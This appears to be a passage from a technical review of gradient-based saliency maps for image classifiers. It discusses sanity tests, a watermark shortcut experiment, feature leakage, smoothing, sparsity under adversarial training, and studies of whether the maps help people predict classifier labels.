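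Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled every map to lie between −1 and 1. For integrated gradients, this removes the sum of the scores, which determines the model if we know it at every input. Their results for this method therefore apply more to the map as displayed than to the original scores.

Failing the test is a serious fault in a method meant for debugging, but passing it proves little, because a method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would also pass. Grad-CAM passed, yet it can highlight a strip of the image that has no effect on the output. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* notes that plain gradients also pass these tests, even though an earlier benchmark by Hooker and colleagues found that they ranked pixels no better than a random order.

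### Identifying a network from its maps

The maps of different trained networks also differ in consistent ways. *Saliency Maps Contain Network "Fingerprints"* (2022) trained a second network to tell which of several image classifiers had produced a saliency map. The second network learned to do this for several saliency methods, and for both plain convolutional networks and ResNets. Some methods shared the same identifying patterns, while others had their own.

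A fingerprint can be unrelated to a classifier's decisions. For example, adding five times the value of the top-left pixel to every logit changes no probability, but it raises the top-left entry of every logit map by 5. A second network could recognise the altered classifier from that one entry. Telling eight classifiers apart takes only three bits, and a map with thousands of entries can hold far more than that. To learn what the maps reveal about decisions, we would have to train the second network to predict the classifier's outputs on other images.

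### The watermark experiment

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether saliency maps reveal that a network has learned a shortcut. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a clue to the answer. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starts.

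The table gives the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row did much worse when the watermark no longer indicated the correct answer, which shows that they had used it. The networks in the second row did about equally well in every test.

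Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods: integrated gradients, the related Gradient SHAP, deconvolution, and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backward through the network. They took the absolute values in each map and divided the average in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 for pictures without the watermark and about 2 for pictures with it, however they had trained the network. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. The difference in training between the networks that used the watermark and those trained with it on half of each class explained only 2% to 3%.

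Those last figures slightly understate what the maps reveal. In that comparison, the presence of the watermark alone accounts for 61% to 70% of the variance, so the difference in training accounts for about 5% to 10% of the remaining variance. That is still very little for someone trying to detect a shortcut from a few maps.

Brightness seems to explain part of the result. When Clark and colleagues inverted the colour code, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright, the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three kinds of training. Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

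We would expect this reversal from any method that multiplies by the input. If a pixel's value changes from x to 1 − x, an equivalent network has gradient −g instead of g. The size of gradient times input then changes from x·|g| to (1 − x)·|g|. For a bright pixel with x = 0.9, it falls from 0.9·|g| to 0.1·|g|, although the prediction is the same. The size of the plain gradient stays at |g|. Clark and colleagues did not test plain gradients, so we can't infer from their results how much a watermark would stand out in those maps.

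A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Again, four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had learned to use lightness.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect striking structures in the test image, largely regardless of the model. The comparison between the first two kinds of network strongly supports this. The evidence is weaker for networks that had never seen a watermark, which had the highest ratios. Those networks' performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared on half of the test images, so the watermarks affected their outputs and a map that highlights one isn't wrong.

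The experiment matters because of a well-known case from 2019, in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses and led researchers to discover that the network was using it as a shortcut. The same kind of map would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not used it. Testing the network on pictures with and without the watermark, as in the table, gives much better evidence of a shortcut.

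### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class than pixels with small ones. They trained a network and ranked each image's pixels by gradient size. They then made two datasets, one keeping only the top-ranked pixels and the other keeping only an equal number of bottom-ranked pixels, and trained new networks on each. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

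This was true for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers. On pictures of clothing, the ranking did no better than a random one. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels led to *higher* accuracy than the top-ranked ones when the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels.

The results were much better for networks with adversarial training, which at each step alters the training images within a small limit to increase the network's error as much as possible, then trains the network on the altered images. With these networks, the top-ranked pixels were more useful on all four datasets, and a larger limit widened the gap. For house numbers, with 10% of the pixels kept, the gap was about 10 to 30 percentage points larger than for ordinary networks.

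This test measures what new networks can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore made a dataset where they could tell which part of the image a network used. Each image had two blocks, stacked in random order. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a meaningless pattern. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking the meaningless block almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

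Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that a map highlights places where the useful feature appears in *other* images. For example, suppose each image has two pixels, one with a mark of 1 or −1 and the other blank, with a value of 0. The sign of the mark determines the class. The model x1 + x2 classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere. At (1, 0), the blank second pixel therefore gets the same score as the first.

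They proved a similar result for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. On a simplified version of their dataset, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large in every block where the signal ever appears and zero in the other blocks. An earlier theorem implies that if training converges, it leads to a classifier with the largest possible margin, though not necessarily this one.

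Leakage is a problem only for some uses of a map. In the two-pixel model, the gradient is misleading about what produced the output at (1, 0), but it correctly indicates that a mark in the second pixel would have the same effect as one in the first. Gradient times input gives (1, 0), which better explains the output on this image but contains no information about the second pixel. The gradient is therefore more useful for predicting outputs on other images.

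### Noisy maps and sharp transitions

Plain gradient maps of photographs look grainy. The graininess isn't measurement error, since the software computes the gradient almost exactly. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* traces much of it to the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. For this 2025 paper, researchers trained networks with the same design but replaced the ReLU with the softplus function,

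(1/β)·ln(1 + exp(βz)),

which bends gradually. The larger β is, the sharper the bend, and as β grows without limit the function becomes a ReLU. They measured how grainy each map was by its average spatial frequency, after replacing scores with ranks. On pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet at two sizes, the maps became grainier on average as β increased.

On the ImageNet subset, the average frequency was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for the network with β = 0.9, in the paper's units. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286 for the ReLU network but made little difference to the smoother network, whose average was already low. The smoother network's cleaner map is still its exact gradient, whereas SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different, blurred function. Training was slower with softplus. To make the comparison fair, the researchers stopped training at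 a set accuracy for each dataset, so the results don't show whether a smooth network can match a ReLU network's best accuracy.

A gradient map is informative if the user knows a curvature bound, and softplus guarantees that one exists. For example, replacing the ReLU in the running example with softplus gives 2·softplus(x1 − x2) + x2, whose gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. With β = 0.9, extrapolating from any map to an input one unit away gives an error of at most 0.45. In a deep network, though, a bound calculated this way also depends on the weights in every layer and can be far too large to be useful.

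We also can't infer the curvature from how grainy a map is. A linear model whose weights look like random noise has a very grainy map but no curvature. Graininess describes how the gradient varies from pixel to pixel within one image, while predictions depend on how it varies from one image to another.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains why small, rapid variations in a network can dominate its saliency maps. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, while SmoothGrad's averaging damps rapid waves. The amount of noise can therefore change which pixels rank highest. For example, the function 0.5·sin(10·x1) + 2·x2 has gradient (5, 2) where x1 is 0. SmoothGrad gives about (3.0, 2) with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and (0.7, 2) with 0.2, so x2 ranks above x1 only at the higher noise level.

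The paper's pictures of a ResNet-50's maps also change visibly with the noise level. Those maps average the squares of the gradients, and the paper's formula for this case mistakenly multiplies the spectra of the model and the noise instead of convolving them. Squares can't cancel, so rapid waves survive the averaging. In the example, the average squared slope with noise of 0.2 is about 12.5 for x1 and 4 for x2, so x1 still ranks above x2. Maps of this kind can still change with the noise level, because with more noise the average includes slopes from farther away.

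### Sparse maps after adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks also tend to have sparse maps, with a few large entries and many close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the limit that adversarial training places on changes to an image, which usually lets each pixel change by up to some small amount ε. To a first approximation, the worst such change moves the output by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so training against it keeps this sum small.

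Keeping the sum small favours sparse gradients. Suppose a linear model must output 2 at the input (2, 1). The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both work. A penalty on the sum of absolute values favours (1, 0), whose sum is 1 rather than 1.2. A penalty on Euclidean length favours (0.8, 0.4), whose length is about 0.89 rather than 1. So we would expect less sparsity if the procedure limited the Euclidean length of the change instead.

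Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the amount of data and the network's width grow, and ε and the weight decay shrink at suitable rates, some sequence of the best networks converges to an optimal classifier. Among all optimal classifiers, this one minimizes the average absolute sum of its gradient plus a multiple of a measure of its complexity. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training, which matches the standard procedure only for certain losses.

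They then tested deeper networks, using ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and existing ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. As the limit ε used in training increased, the absolute sum of the gradient entries fell and the share of entries below a fixed threshold rose, even at small limits that barely affected accuracy. Shrinking the whole gradient would also put more entries below a fixed threshold, but sparsity also rose by the Hoyer measure, which doesn't depend on scale. Neither weight decay nor training with a limit on Euclidean length increased sparsity, as the explanation predicts.

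A sparse map isn't necessarily a better basis for predictions. If we knew that the sum of the gradient's absolute values never exceeded G, we could conclude that changing every pixel by up to t would change the output by at most G·t, but we wouldn't need a map for that. The experiments measured averages over test images, which don't guarantee such a bound, and a small gradient can still change direction quickly. Like score matching, adversarial training produces cleaner maps by changing the network, so its maps don't explain the original network.

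### What people could predict

In the experiment by Colin and colleagues described at the start, plain gradient maps helped people predict how a classifier would label leaves, but not how one would label ImageNet photographs. Each participant studied 15 images in three rounds of five and took a test on seven new images after each round. About 30 people tried each kind of map. To test whether any highlighting helps, perhaps by making people pay more attention, a control group saw maps that highlighted the most eye-catching parts of each picture, regardless of the classifier.

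The table shows accuracy over the three rounds relative to people who saw no maps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet (kit foxes and red foxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
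| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated highlighting | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, although it discards much of the gradient. The classifier relied on the background, so participants only had to discover whether it used the animal or its surroundings, and a coarse map is enough for that. They were choosing between a few simple rules, which 15 maps can distinguish, although the same maps would be consistent with many functions in an unrestricted class.

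The foxes were harder because the maps highlighted similar-looking regions in both species. Colin and colleagues argue that a map shows which part of an image influences a classifier, but not what the classifier responds to there. If a map highlights the ears, a reader still doesn't know whether their shape, width or something else matters. In support of this, the maps helped less, across methods and datasets, when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is a correlation over only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

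Two other explanations fit the results less well. Colin and colleagues measured each method's faithfulness by deleting its top-ranked pixels and seeing how far the classifier's score fell. Methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. The visual complexity of the maps did not explain the failure on foxes either.

The fox result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Each group gave about 210 answers in the last round. If we treat these as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between plain gradient maps and no maps runs from about −10 to +9 percentage points. The participants were laypeople recruited online who spent five to eight minutes on the task, so experts with more time might learn more from the same maps.

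### Training networks to match human maps

Networks' saliency maps might be easier to use if networks relied on the same parts of an image as people do. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the gradient maps of 84 ImageNet networks with maps of what people considered important. The human maps came from an online game, covering 196,499 images, in which a player revealed parts of a picture until a neural network recognised the object.

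They measured the rank correlation between each network's maps and the human ones, and divided it by the correlation between the maps from two halves of the human players, which was 0.66. The best network scored 38%. Among networks more accurate than that one, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose, and the most accurate network, which labelled 85.8% of images correctly, scored 22%. People tend to mark the middle of the picture, and using the average human map for every image scored higher than about half of the networks.

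Fel and colleagues then used the neural harmonizer to train four networks to match the human maps. The score of one of them, a vision transformer, rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. The other three also matched the human maps better without losing accuracy.

They also checked whether the networks' *behaviour* became more human. They showed 199 people pictures with only some of the important parts visible and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. People's accuracy rose as more of the picture became visible, and the harmonized vision transformer followed this curve more closely than the ordinary one, although nobody had trained it to. This is better evidence than the maps alone, but the curve is an average over pictures, so two observers with the same curve can make their mistakes on different images.

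Fel's theorem requires equal gradients at every input, so even a perfect match at 196,499 images would not constrain the network elsewhere without a further assumption, such as a curvature bound. The harmonizer also subtracts each map's average and divides by its standard deviation before comparing, so some differences between models would go undetected even if their maps were compared at every input. For example, adding 0.001 times the sum of all the pixel values to a class's logit adds 0.001 to every entry of its map, which subtracting the average removes. Yet for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, this raises the logit by about 150 more for a white image than for a black one. Training for correct labels would discourage such a change on the training images, but training to match maps would not.

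A finite set of images can support a claim about averages. If we test a network on 1,000 new images chosen at random from some source, the average correlation between its saliency maps and human maps on that sample is within 0.09 of the average over the whole source, with 95% confidence. This test needs no assumption about curvature, but it covers only images from that source and only the similarity of the maps. To learn how often the network's answers match people's, we would have to compare the answers directly.
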